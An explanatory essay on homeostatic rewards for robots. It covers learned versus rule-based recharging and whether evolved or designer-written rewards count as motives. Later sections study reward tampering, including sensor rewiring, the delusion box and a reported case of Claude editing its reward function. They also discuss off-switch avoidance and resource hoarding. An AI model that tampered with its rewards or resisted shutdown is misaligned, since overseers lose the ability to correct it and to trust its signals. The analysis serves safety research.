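The internal cost grows as charge, temperature or another internal quantity leaves its preferred range, and λ sets the cost's weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from outweighing serious internal trouble. Subtracting the cost alone doesn't guarantee that. If flying below 20 per cent charge has an internal cost of 1 and λ is 2, the drone will refuse a parcel worth 1 point but accept one worth 3.

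A hard constraint removes that choice by blocking any flight that would leave the drone too little charge to get home, however valuable the parcel. This is safer if the estimate of the charge needed is right. But the drone then never experiences a dangerously low battery, so it learns how to use the charge available to it without learning why it should keep some in reserve.

To learn what charging is for, a robot would have to discover which objects or places restore its energy. Yoshida's agent did this with food in a grid of nine squares. An experimenter could test for it in a physical robot by providing two identical docks, only one of which supplies current, and swapping them after the robot had learned to use the working one. If the robot were rewarded for a rise in its measured charge, it would get nothing from the dead dock and could learn to switch. Rewarding it for touching a dock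 would give it no incentive to switch, because the dead dock would earn the same reward.

### Why hardware experiments are rare

Learning to recharge by trial and error takes a long time on a real robot. Yoshida's simulated agent died thousands of times while learning to eat. If a Go2 walks for 174 minutes and then needs two hours to recharge, draining and recharging its battery 1,000 times would take almost seven months nonstop. Learning to avoid overheating would be quicker but still slow. Ségas and colleagues let their robot cool for 90 minutes at the end of each long calibration run. If the robot cooled for that long after every 19-minute walk to shutdown, 1,000 failures would take about 11 weeks.

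A physical robot also can't undo damage. If it loses power on a staircase, it may fall and break a leg. Random movements during exploration wear out its motors and gears. Someone has to collect the robot each time it stops away from its charger.

Training in simulation avoids most of these problems, but the simulation has to predict how the real robot's internal state will change. When Ségas and colleagues fitted their thermal model without measurements of electrical power, it could still match the recorded temperatures, but some of its values became physically impossible and its predictions for new runs got worse. A simulation of battery charge could mislead a robot in the same way, for example if it modeled an old battery as draining as steadily as a new one.

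Commercial incentives probably matter too. A docking rule is cheap and usually works, so a company that only wants its vacuum cleaners to recharge has little reason to spend months training them to do it.

### Rules against learning

A docking rule works the first time the battery runs low, and an engineer can read it to check what the robot will do at any charge level. A learned policy may need thousands of attempts, and its designers have to test it in many situations to find where it fails.

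The Go2's thermal shutdown is a similar rule, and it remained in force while the learned policies were walking. It protects the motors however the robot moves, but only by stopping the robot. It would be very hard to write a rule for finding a cooler gait, which means coordinating twelve motors on stairs and slopes under different loads. Ségas and colleagues mention that one team instead slowed its robot down in summer trials, and another used liquid cooling in the legs of the humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026. Such cooling adds weight and cost and uses more power.

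Reinforcement learning is less useful for a robot that only has to decide when to dock. An engineer can instead program the robot to estimate the charge it needs to get home and add a reserve. If the estimate is 18 percentage points and the reserve is 10, the robot leaves at 28 per cent. A fixed threshold of 20 per cent would send it back too early if the trip used 5 points, and too late if it used 25.

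Learning becomes more useful when that estimate depends on conditions that are hard to specify, such as wind, a worn battery or the chance that another robot is using the charger. It can also help when the robot must weigh the value of its remaining work against the risk of running out of power. A sensible design might have the robot learn the estimate but keep the rule, so the reserve protects it when the estimate is slightly wrong.

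No study seems to have directly compared a learned recharging policy with a well-tuned docking rule on the same physical robot. Ségas and colleagues made a similar comparison for motor heat, but mainly against another learned gait. A fair test for recharging would give both methods the same work and measure how much the robot completed and how often it ran out of charge. It would also include changes that neither designer had planned for, since a rule tuned to familiar conditions may be impossible to beat under those conditions.

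## If a designer writes the reward, has the drive been learned?

A robot might discover for itself where its charger is and what charging does, but it would still be learning from a reward that somebody wrote. A critic can object that the robot learned only how to stay charged, and that the motive was in the reward from the start. The usual reply is that animals don't learn to want food or avoid pain either, because evolution supplied those rewards. In a few experiments, simulated evolution or an automated search has supplied the rewards for artificial agents too.

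### The case against calling it learned

If an engineer puts a minus sign in front of the drive-reduction reward and retrains the robot from scratch with the same algorithm, it will learn to avoid the charger and run its battery flat. If the engineer instead replaces battery charge in the formula with the fullness of the dust bin, the robot will learn to keep its bin at the setpoint. Anyone who reads the formula can predict what the robot will work towards before it has any experience.

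Experience can't correct the formula either. A robot whose setpoint is too low to keep it running may shut down hundreds of times without the setpoint changing. The robot has learned a behaviour, and perhaps the value of different situations, but not a motive.

Moving the reward calculation into the robot's body wouldn't answer the objection. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that an animal's reward signals also arise inside its body, for example in its dopamine system. They treat the body as an internal part of the learner's environment, so every reward is internal. Reinforcement learning theory can't settle the dispute, because its algorithms work the same way wherever the rewards come from.

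### The reply from evolution

A rat doesn't have to learn that sweet food tastes good or that a burn hurts. These are *primary rewards* (or punishments), which Singh and colleagues say evolved because they mattered for reproduction. The rat does learn which lever brings the food and which surface burns. If a robot has no drive of its own because its reward was supplied, then the rat's hunger isn't its own either, which few people would accept.

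Comparing the robot's motive to a rat's hunger shows that a motive can be genuine without being learned. The rat didn't learn its hunger, so the comparison gives no reason to think the robot learned its motive.

The critic can also point out that rats get hungry because their hungry ancestors ate, survived and left offspring, whereas the robot has its reward because an engineer wanted it to stay charged. This difference would shrink if the robot's reward came from a process in which agents with useful goals survived and others died.

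### Inherited goals

Ackley and Littman (1992) built such a process in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* to test whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated creatures lived in a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a move, and the evaluation network turned the same information into a number rating how good the situation was.

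The reward was the change in that number from one step to the next. Suppose the evaluation network gives 0.4 when a plant is four squares away and 0.5 when it is three squares away. A step towards the plant gives a reward of 0.1, which makes the action network more likely to choose that move again. Ackley and Littman did not specify that plants were good, but a creature whose evaluation network gave lower numbers near plants would train itself to walk away from food and would probably starve before it reproduced. The evaluation network stayed fixed during a creature's life, so goals could improve only over generations.

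Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation, but they reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment and ran each type of agent 4,000 times. They also tested agents that used *decision lists* (ordered sets of if-then rules) instead of neural networks.

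The table shows the average number of steps before a population died out. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped every run at 2,000 steps and counted any surviving population as having lasted that long.

| What shaped the behaviour | Neural networks | Decision lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |

Combining learning and evolution worked best with both designs, as in the original experiment, but inherited goals helped less than one might expect. Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps. With neural networks, learning alone added 151 steps, and combining it with evolution added only 61 more. Evolution without learning did slightly worse than random movement. The design of the policy mattered more, since creatures that used decision lists and only learned outlasted those that used neural networks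 and both learned and evolved.

These runs may have been too short for selection to have much effect, since Ackley and Littman followed one population for more than 3 million steps. The success of learning alone is harder to explain, because without inheritance nothing adapts the evaluation network to the world, so these creatures were presumably learning to pursue random goals.

Ackley and Littman's long run also showed that creatures can behave well despite inheriting bad goals. Creatures born able to evade carnivores no longer needed to learn how, so selection stopped removing evaluation networks that would have taught them the wrong response, an effect known as *shielding*. A creature could flee from carnivores all its life even though its inherited goals would have taught it to approach them, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had inherited a motive to avoid them.

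A learned behaviour can also become inherited over generations. If approaching plants helps creatures survive, selection favours those that need less learning to do it, and their descendants may eventually do it from birth. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*.

### A reward for water that nobody wrote

A creature's goals are hard to infer from the weights of its evaluation network. Singh and colleagues used a simpler world and a short list of possible rewards, so they could test every reward and see which was best. This exhaustive search took the place of evolution.

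The agent lived in a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners varied between simulated lives. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, and drinking stopped its thirst for about ten steps on average. The agent couldn't eat while thirsty, so it had to keep travelling between the two corners.

The agent's *fitness*, the score by which Singh and colleagues judged each reward, was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to this score. The agent learned from a separate reward that could depend on both hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 versions of it, each over lives of 75,000 steps. The best version was:

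| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry almost all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward was 0.04 lower when the agent was thirsty than when it was not, although no one had specified that thirst was bad. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. Some rewards, however, penalised thirst so heavily that agents spent too little time eating.

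An agent with unlimited time to learn would not need the penalty. It could sense its own thirst, so it could eventually learn from a hunger-only reward that drinking made eating possible. The penalty sped up learning because the agent's reward improved as soon as it drank, rather than only after it crossed the grid and ate. Whether an agent benefits from valuing water for its own sake, or only as a means to food, therefore depends partly on how well it learns.

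Negative rewards probably also helped by encouraging the agent to explore. The agent began with estimates close to zero for every action, so when it tried one and received −0.05, that action began to look worse than the ones it hadn't tried. The simplest hunger-only reward gave zero for every hungry step, so it didn't encourage exploration in this way, and agents trained on it did very poorly.

In a second experiment, the food was inside boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave the agent a reward just for opening a box, so the agent practised on empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. A reward can lead an agent to learn a useful skill long before it needs it, as play may do for young animals.

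Singh and colleagues conclude that evolved rewards turn distant pressures on reproduction into immediate pressures on behaviour. If so, evolution would be more likely to produce separate rewards for food, water and safety than a single reward for staying alive. Their agents could not die, however, so the experiments show that a search can find a need the designer did not specify, but not that it can find a survival drive.

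Other researchers have evolved only part of the reward. According to Singh and colleagues, a 2008 method by Uchibe and Doya, of the Cyber Rodent project, evolved extra rewards but used a special learning algorithm to ensure that the designer's reward still determined the final policy. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions work that evolved shaping rewards that don't change which policy is best. In such systems, evolution can find rewards that guide learning better, but the designer still supplies the motive.

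### Inheriting the reward but not the action

In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005) asked how much an agent should inherit and how much it should learn. Each of their simulated agents had one or two drives. A drive was a level that decayed over time, and an agent did best to keep it at 1. Apart from this decay, each action raised the level by 0.1, lowered it by 0.1 or left it unchanged.

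In one design, an agent's genes specified how much reward it received for each change in level. The agent had to learn which actions caused which changes. After at least 10,000 learning cycles, it started a test at the lowest level and scored points for reaching satiation and staying there. Agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce. In another design, the agents inherited the value of each action directly and learned nothing.

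With one drive and unchanging actions, both designs sometimes produced perfect agents, but the learners improved in fewer generations. With two drives and strict scoring, evolution alone had not found a perfect solution after 50,000 generations.

Damoulas and colleagues then reversed the effect of every action at each generation, so actions that had helped the parents harmed their offspring. The learners coped after initial fluctuations, because they inherited a preference for satiation and learned for themselves how to reach it. The agents that inherited action values scored poorly and erratically. Even when the reversals came only every 600 generations, these agents' scores dropped sharply each time.

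This is good evidence that inheriting goals and learning methods can be advantageous, but weaker evidence that evolution can create a goal, because the score already rewarded satiation, which the evolved rewards came to favour. The reversals also changed only which actions led to satiation. If a high level had suddenly become harmful, the inherited reward would have trained every agent to pursue the wrong state.

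### What an agent can acquire within one life

Learning can make new things valuable even when the original reward stays fixed. Suppose a lamp comes on one step before a charger supplies current, and the current then takes a robot from 60 to 80 per cent charge, for a drive-reduction reward of 400. With γ = 0.9, the robot learns to value the lit lamp at about 360. After that, an action that turns on the lamp immediately raises the robot's expected reward, so the robot can learn that action before any current flows. Psychologists call such a cue a *secondary reward*.

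The lamp's value still depends on the charge. If the charger breaks and each failure lowers the robot's estimate of that value by a tenth, the estimate falls to 324 after one failure and below 36 after 22. A secondary reward of this kind is therefore not a lasting motive.

Stored values like the lamp's are also slow to reflect a sudden change in need, but many experiments have shown that animals can sometimes adjust immediately when their bodily state changes (Millidge, Walton and Bogacz, 2022). In one, rats learned that a lever signalled an unpleasantly salty liquid. After losing sodium, they approached the lever straight away, although it had never brought them anything they liked.

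Rats have to learn some other links between needs and remedies. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes hungry rats that could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. When they later became thirsty, they didn't treat sugar water as especially satisfying unless they had already drunk it while thirsty. Rats are born with thirst, but they apparently have to learn some of the things that relieve it.

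In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues allow that an animal may be born with a taste signal that predicts how a food will affect its body, or may learn the signal by correcting its errors. They cite evidence that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them better. A robot could similarly learn how much each charger supplies. If it expected 20 points from a worn charger and received only 12, it could lower its estimate and try another charger next time.

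A setpoint that shifts with experience is closer to an acquired motive, because the setpoint determines which changes count as rewards. An acquired setpoint can also work against survival. Yoshida and colleagues mention a model of cocaine addiction with a moving setpoint, which reproduced escalating drug use and relapse. They also cite *Where does value come from?*, in which Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people set financial goals that work as setpoints. Someone who decides to save £5,000 has a target that no gene specifies, although a critic could say that the money is only a means of meeting older needs.

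Someone has to write the rule that moves a robot's setpoint. Suppose the setpoint follows the robot's average charge. In a building with few chargers, the average might settle at 20 per cent, and the setpoint would drift down from 80 to 20. The robot's drive would fall from 3,600 to 0 without any gain in charge, leaving it no reason to look for a charger.

A more protective rule might raise the setpoint by 5 points after every unplanned shutdown and lower it by 1 point after every week without one. If an ageing battery caused four shutdowns in a week, the setpoint would rise from 50 to 70 per cent. The robot would have acquired a target that no one chose, and another robot might acquire a different one. But the engineer would still have decided that shutdowns should raise the setpoint, so the objection would apply to the rule instead of the number.

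### Does evolution end the regress?

The same regress arises when a reward evolves, because the critic can ask who chose the conditions of selection. Damoulas and colleagues chose to score agents on satiation, and Singh and colleagues chose to count steps without hunger. Singh and colleagues also built a world in which a thirsty agent could not eat, and they limited the candidate rewards to combinations of hunger and thirst, so the search could not have found a reward for anything else.

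Ackley and Littman's design comes closest to ending the regress because it needs no separate fitness score. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, creatures need 60 units of energy to reproduce, moving uses 0.3 units, and eating a plant restores up to 100, so goals that lead creatures to food tend to spread. But the programmers chose those figures, and other goals would have spread under different rules. If creatures could reproduce only beside a carnivore, selection might favour a goal of approaching danger.

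However, a designer can choose the conditions without choosing the motive. Singh and colleagues made water necessary for eating, but the search determined how much the agent should dislike thirst. Similarly, dog breeders chose which retrievers would reproduce partly by how well they fetched, yet few people would say that a retriever doesn't really want to fetch. So a person's role in shaping a motive doesn't seem enough to disqualify it. The comparison is limited, because breeders started with animals that already had needs of their own.

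A harder question is whether the reward's history matters. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* calls a reward aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises fitness, and proposes building in this alignment so that learning alone can do what evolution does. Suppose one robot inherits such a reward after thousands of generations, and an engineer writes the same reward into another. The two robots would learn and behave alike. Someone who thinks a motive's origin matters can still say that only the first has a drive of its own, but anyone who thinks only a robot's present workings matter has to treat them the same. On that second view, evolution adds nothing that the engineer could not have written.

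An individual robot doesn't learn an evolved reward. The population acquires it over generations, and each robot starts life with it. Evolving the reward can therefore partly answer the objection that a person wrote the motive, but the robot still hasn't learned it. Many systems don't evolve the reward at all. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), for example, compares agents that inherit parts of their neural networks with agents that learn them, but the program still defines the reward for learning within a lifetime.

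The table shows where the parts come from in each type of system.

| System | Written by a person | Evolved or found by search | Learned within one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum with a docking rule | Battery threshold and docking action | Nothing | In some models, a map |
| Agent with a drive-reduction reward | Setpoint and drive formula | Nothing | Values of situations and a policy |
| Robot with an adjustable setpoint | Drive formula and rule for moving the setpoint | Nothing | Setpoint, values and a policy |
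| Ackley and Littman's creatures | World, learning rule and conditions for reproduction | Evaluation network and starting action network | Changes to the action network |
| Singh and colleagues' agents | World, fitness score and list of possible rewards | Reward for each combination of hunger and thirst | Locations of food and water, and routes between them |
| Damoulas and colleagues' learners | Actions, target level and test score | Reward for each change in level | Which actions raise the level |
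| Damoulas and colleagues' non-learners | Actions, target level and test score | Values of actions | Nothing |
| Rat | Nothing | Hunger, thirst and other primary rewards | Values of cues and places, and some remedies for needs |

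## Does the agent protect itself, or only its energy reading?

When a robot is trained to recharge itself, a sensor measures the battery's charge and a program calculates the reward from the sensor's reading. The reading normally follows the charge, so a robot that learns to raise one also raises the other. But if the robot finds a way to raise the reading without charging the battery, the same reward can teach it to tamper with the sensor instead.

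### Changing the reading instead of the battery

Suppose a robot is on its charger at 20 per cent. Its setpoint is 80 per cent, its drive is the square of the gap between its charge and the setpoint, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each step of charging adds 20 points. Three steps bring it to the setpoint and earn rewards of 2,000, 1,200 and 400, for a discounted total of 3,404.

Suppose the robot can also reach the sensor's wiring and hold the reading at 80. The calculated drive falls from 3,600 to 0 in one step, so the robot earns a reward of 3,600. No policy that leaves the sensor alone can earn more, because the discounted total of a drive-reduction reward can't exceed the starting drive.

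If the robot then stops charging, its battery will run flat. Whether this affects its total depends on how the program treats a shutdown. If the run ends with the reading at 80, the robot keeps the 3,600. If the program counts a shutdown as a gap of 80 points, a shutdown 20 steps later carries a penalty of 6,400, which discounting reduces to 778. The total then falls to 2,822, and actually charging the battery becomes the better choice.

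However, the robot could do even better by holding the reading fixed and continuing to charge. It would have to judge its charge in some other way, perhaps from the time since it last docked, but it would keep the 3,600 and avoid the shutdown. An observer would see the robot dock on time, even though it was charging only to avoid the shutdown penalty.

A robot could also tamper with the reward itself by writing a large number into the memory where the program stores it. Nothing would limit this reward to 3,600.

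Most robots can't tamper with their rewards in these ways. A vacuum cleaner can't rewire its battery sensor, and a robot whose learning is switched off may not calculate a reward at all. But some tampering requires no access to the wiring. For example, a robot rewarded for a low motor temperature might learn to press the temperature sensor against a cold pipe. Sutton and Barto assume that the agent can't change its reward at will, and a robot's designers have to ensure that it can't.

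### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with idealised agents based on AIXI. Each agent has a *delusion box*, an imaginary device that can change observations before the agent receives them. At every step, the agent chooses both an action in the outside world and a program for the box to run.

A reward-seeking agent observes its reward, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Ring and Orseau calculated how confident the agent must be that it has such a box before using it is the better choice. If its average reward without the box would be 0.5, it will use the box once it puts the probability at 67 per cent, if not earlier. If that average would be 0.9, the figure is 91 per cent, because the box would increase its reward by less.

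Two of the other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, and it uses the box to produce observations that satisfy the goal. The other tries to predict its observations, and it uses the box to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because observations it invents can't teach it about the world outside.

None of the agents can die in this first version. Ring and Orseau then placed each agent's program inside its environment, where something could overwrite it, and added an agent whose only aim was to keep its original program intact. They expected this survival agent to avoid the box's interference because it needs accurate information about threats.

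"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" shows that a reward-seeking agent can behave exactly like a survival agent. In the case analysed, the only possible replacement for the agent's program is a simple one that sets the reward to 0. The delusion box, which lets the agent alter its own observations, can fix the reward at 1 while leaving the other observations accurate. The agent then receives the maximum reward for as long as its original program survives, and nothing afterwards. Its best policy is therefore to protect its program, even though its reward no longer depends on anything it achieves in the world.

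This equivalence depends on what the replacement program does. If it also kept the reward at 1, the agent would lose no reward when the old program was replaced, and the argument would no longer apply. The agent protects its program because the program is the source of its reward. A robot that fixes its gauge at 80 and continues to charge is in a similar position.

Ring and Orseau's result applies to an agent that already knows how its environment works. They think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. They also describe their reasoning as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs.

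### Learners that exploit faulty sensors

Ordinary learning algorithms exploit false observations when they encounter them in training. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, placed an agent in a grid where it earned reward for watering tomatoes, which dried out at random. The grid also contained a bucket that made every square look like a watered tomato. When trained in the usual way, the agent learned to use the bucket and neglected the real plants.

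They also added sensor faults to simulated walking robots. In one case, a hard impact at high forward speed triggered a false bonus, as though a motion sensor had reached its limit. The standard learner collected the bonus and did worse at its real task as a result.

Opryshko and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which an agent uses its current values to judge a possible change in its behaviour. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then uses the agent's existing estimates of reward to score how each copy would behave. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience. Agents with this safeguard performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

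A robot with the same safeguard might not learn to cut a wire for reward, because its existing estimates would score a policy of cutting wires and not charging low. But those estimates must come from reliable information. Opryshko and colleagues first trained their agents on experiences without tampering. In the tomato task, the safeguard worked only when the agents also had a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort.

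Similarly, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard suggests defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its observations. A robot designed this way might estimate its charge from the battery's voltage, the current it has used and the time since it last docked. It would predict that cutting the sensor wire leaves the real charge unchanged, so it would gain nothing by cutting it. Hibbard acknowledges that the model has to be accurate, but points out that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

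### Overeating

Animals can also obtain reward without meeting the corresponding need. They seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin explain that the taste leads animals to mistakenly expect saccharin to reduce their hunger. Conversely, food injected into a vein supplies energy but isn't rewarding.

To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus for taste, T, to the usual reward:

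reward = D(before) − D(after) + T

T is zero for ordinary food and positive for especially tasty food. The simulated agents started 50 units below their setpoint. Those with ordinary food ate until they reached the setpoint and then stayed near it. Those with tasty food, which had the same nutritional content, ate more and settled above it. When agents could choose between the two foods, they preferred the tasty one and again settled above the setpoint.

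The bonus changes the reward for a meal just as raising the setpoint would. If the drive is the squared gap between the internal state and the setpoint, and each portion raises the internal state by K, a bonus of T per portion in effect raises the setpoint by T/(2K). A bonus of 100 raises it by 5 when portions are 10 units, but by only 2.5 when they are 20 units, because the animal gets fewer bonuses for the same amount of nutrition.

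The same formula describes a faulty sensor. An animal that underestimates its internal state by T/(2K) would value each meal exactly as the animal with the taste bonus does. An observer who measured only how much an animal valued its meals couldn't tell whether it had a taste bonus, a higher setpoint or an inaccurate sense of hunger.

A designer could make the same mistake by adding a docking bonus to a robot's drive-reduction reward. Suppose the bonus is 100 and the robot's battery is at its setpoint of 80 per cent. The robot loses 100 by letting the battery fall to 70 per cent, then earns 200, including the bonus, by charging it back to 80. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the cycle is worth −100 + 0.9 × 200 = 80, so the robot gains by creating a need and then meeting it. Without the bonus, the same cycle would be worth −10, and the robot would do better to keep its battery at the setpoint.

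Keramati and Gutkin based the bonus on evidence that tasty food can stimulate the brain's reward system even after an animal has taken in enough energy. Their simulation shows that such a bonus is enough to cause overeating, but not that it is why people or animals overeat.

### From charging to the off switch

A robot that has an accurate sensor and learns to value charging won't necessarily resist being turned off. If nobody used its off switch during training, the values it learned cover places and levels of charge but not the switch. When someone reaches for the switch, the robot might move away by chance, since a neural network's response to an unfamiliar situation is hard to predict, but nothing in its training taught it to resist.

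The way agents learn to avoid extreme hunger doesn't help them learn to avoid an off switch. In another of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its setpoint, with no knowledge of which actions were good, and moved one unit at a time. Over a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. Each step outwards brought a small punishment, so the agent learned to turn back long before it reached an extreme state. An off switch comes with no such warnings, because a robot can be fully charged at one moment and off the next.

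If people do use the switch during training, what the robot learns depends on what happens after it is switched off. A robot uses almost no power while it is off. If its battery is at 80 per cent both when it goes off and when it comes back on, it loses no reward. It may even get more reward by being off than by working, because work drains the battery away from the setpoint.

Suppose instead that the battery is old and drains from 80 to 40 per cent whenever the robot is off. If the program counts this as a rise in drive, the robot loses 1,600 in reward and can learn to avoid the switch. An experimenter could train one group of robots with each kind of battery, then compare how the groups respond when someone reaches for the switch. If only the robots with draining batteries moved away, their energy motive would have extended to a new threat, being switched off, because it lowers their charge.

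A robot that plans ahead might resist an off switch it had never seen used. It would need a model that predicted what the switch does and how much reward would follow. For example, the can-collecting robot expects a future reward of 12.4 when its battery is low. If its model predicts a reward of 0 after switch-off, and blocking the switch would reduce its reward by only 1, then blocking it is the plan with the highest expected reward.

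The same reasoning gives a different result if the robot is rewarded only for drive reduction. At 20 per cent charge, it can expect a reward of 3,404 from charging, so it has a reason to delay the switch-off. Once it reaches the setpoint, it has no more reward to gain and so no reason to delay. Theorems about power-seeking concern how widely an incentive to avoid shutdown arises across different goals, but a reward for charging doesn't create that incentive in every situation.

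### Having enough and saving for later

A homeostatic motive has a limit because energy above the setpoint brings a penalty. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which thirsty animals received some of their water by mouth and some through a tube into the stomach. The animals stopped seeking water after the same total amount, however it was divided, and simulated agents did the same. Taste affected how hard they worked for water, but the actual state of the body determined when they stopped.

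For a robot, this limit applies only to energy in its own battery. Spare battery packs on a shelf don't raise its internal charge, so it can collect them without passing its setpoint. They would be useful if the charger might fail.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a power cut that would leave the robot at 20 per cent charge, with a drive of 3,600. A spare pack would prevent that loss of charge, lowering the expected drive by 360. Fetching the pack uses 5 points of charge and temporarily raises the drive by 25, so the trip is worthwhile. A second pack helps only if the power cut lasts another day. If that has a 1 per cent chance, the second pack lowers the expected drive by 36 and is still worth fetching. A third pack, with a 0.1 per cent chance of being needed, isn't worth fetching because it lowers the expected drive by only 3.6, less than the 25 added by the trip.

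The robot therefore stops at two packs, but a different estimate of the risk could lead it to collect many more. If fetching a pack had no downside, each extra one would have some value as long as there was any chance of needing it. The robot could also protect its energy supply by keeping other robots away from the charger or stopping people from unplugging it. So even a robot with a limited need for energy might interfere with others when its battery was full.

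Keramati and Gutkin didn't simulate hoarding, but their agents learned to act before a need arose and to avoid the risk of severe shortages. An agent that could also store energy might combine these behaviors by hoarding.

### Another agent's energy

An energy motive could also extend to other agents. Yoshida and Man ran preliminary experiments to test whether one agent would learn to feed another (*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, 2024). They expanded this work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

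In the simplest experiment, one agent had food and its partner did not. Each agent's energy was either high or low. At each step, the agent with food could eat, which kept its own energy high, or pass food to its partner. If it passed the food, its energy had a 10 per cent chance of falling. The simulation ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with food. The basic version had a drive based only on its own energy. Another could also observe its partner's energy. A third couldn't observe this, but its drive included half of its partner's drive:

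D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth version combined this shared drive with the ability to observe the partner's energy.

Agents without the shared drive rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner needed it. The shared drive led agents to feed their partners and made both agents last much longer. Agents that could also see their partner's energy were better at passing food when it was needed.

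An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Feeding a hungry partner reduces the shared drive by about 1.47, while the risk to the agent's own energy adds about 0.29 on average. If the partner isn't hungry, passing food prevents an average loss of 0.15, so the agent does better to eat the food itself. An agent with the shared drive therefore benefits from knowing when its partner is hungry. An agent without the shared drive gets no reward for passing food and risks its own energy.

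The failures also show that the basic agent had learned from its reward to maintain its energy level rather than to stay in operation. When its partner starved, the simulation ended for both, so an agent with a motive to keep itself running would have had a selfish reason to share. But ending the simulation carried no separate penalty, and the basic agent could keep its own energy high until the last step.

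The same pattern appeared when agents had to carry food along a row of squares, and when both agents could move freely in two dimensions. An agent with too little energy couldn't move there, but with the shared drive, its partner learned to fetch food and revive it.

In a further experiment, the agent couldn't observe its partner's energy directly. Each agent's energy produced an outward "expression", a set of five numbers. The agent with food learned how its own expressions related to its energy, then used this to interpret its partner's expressions. In the row of squares, agents that only interpreted these expressions survived together for about 350 steps on average, compared with more than 2,100 with the shared drive. An agent can learn to recognise another's need, but in these experiments the designers had to supply the drive to act on it.

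### Does the agent want reward?

The argument for tampering was based on the policy that would collect the most reward, but a trained robot may not follow that policy. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot's network led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later learns how the button works, it has no reason to press it unless training has also strengthened a tendency to seek reward. By the same argument, a robot trained to charge its battery may ignore its sensor wiring, even if tampering with it would earn more reward.

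He compares this with evolution, which selected animals for how well they passed on their genes but didn't produce humans whose main goal is to copy their DNA. He also argues that an agent that cares about clearing rubbish would have a reason not to press the button, because pressing it could change what the agent cares about. He accepts that AIXI would seek reward, but doesn't think real trained systems are becoming more like AIXI. If he is right, Ring and Orseau's conclusions may not apply to most trained systems.

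Even if Turner is right, an agent can still learn to tamper. If a robot hits its sensor by accident during training and receives a large reward, it will become more likely to hit it again. The agents that used the bucket in the tomato experiment could have learned to do so this way. Their behaviour shows that reward can reinforce tampering, but it doesn't show that they wanted reward for its own sake.

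The argument is weaker for agents that plan. Turner limited it mainly to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. A planning agent may calculate the reward it expects from each action and choose the action with the highest, in which case reward is its goal by design. Laurencon and colleagues' agent, which chose its actions by predicting its future drive, came close to this. If such an agent's model included the sensor, the agent could predict the benefits of tampering with it before trying. Ordinary training might also produce a network that learns to plan for reward internally.

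Turner has since revised part of his position. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* says he had overlooked that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their existing reasoning about it. He still predicts that this won't normally make reward a model's main goal, citing an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also acknowledges that researchers can't yet reliably tell why a model took an action, so rare tampering is limited evidence about its motives.

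Some readers who replied to the essay disagreed. One thought it plausible that AI systems would come to care about reward itself, and noted that people become addicted to drugs. Another compared the problem to obesity, since people can get more reward from modern food without altering their brains.

An experimenter could test whether a robot values energy or only its gauge reading by offering it two docks. The first would charge the battery but leave the gauge stuck at 20 per cent, while the second would raise the gauge to 80 per cent without charging the battery. If the robot could try both and keep learning, an ordinary algorithm would tend to steer it to the second dock, because only that dock would bring a reward. The robot's first choice would be more informative, provided it could predict what each dock would do. If it chose the first dock, it would have learned to value energy even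 when charging brought no reward.

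## Can a machine need energy in the way an animal does?

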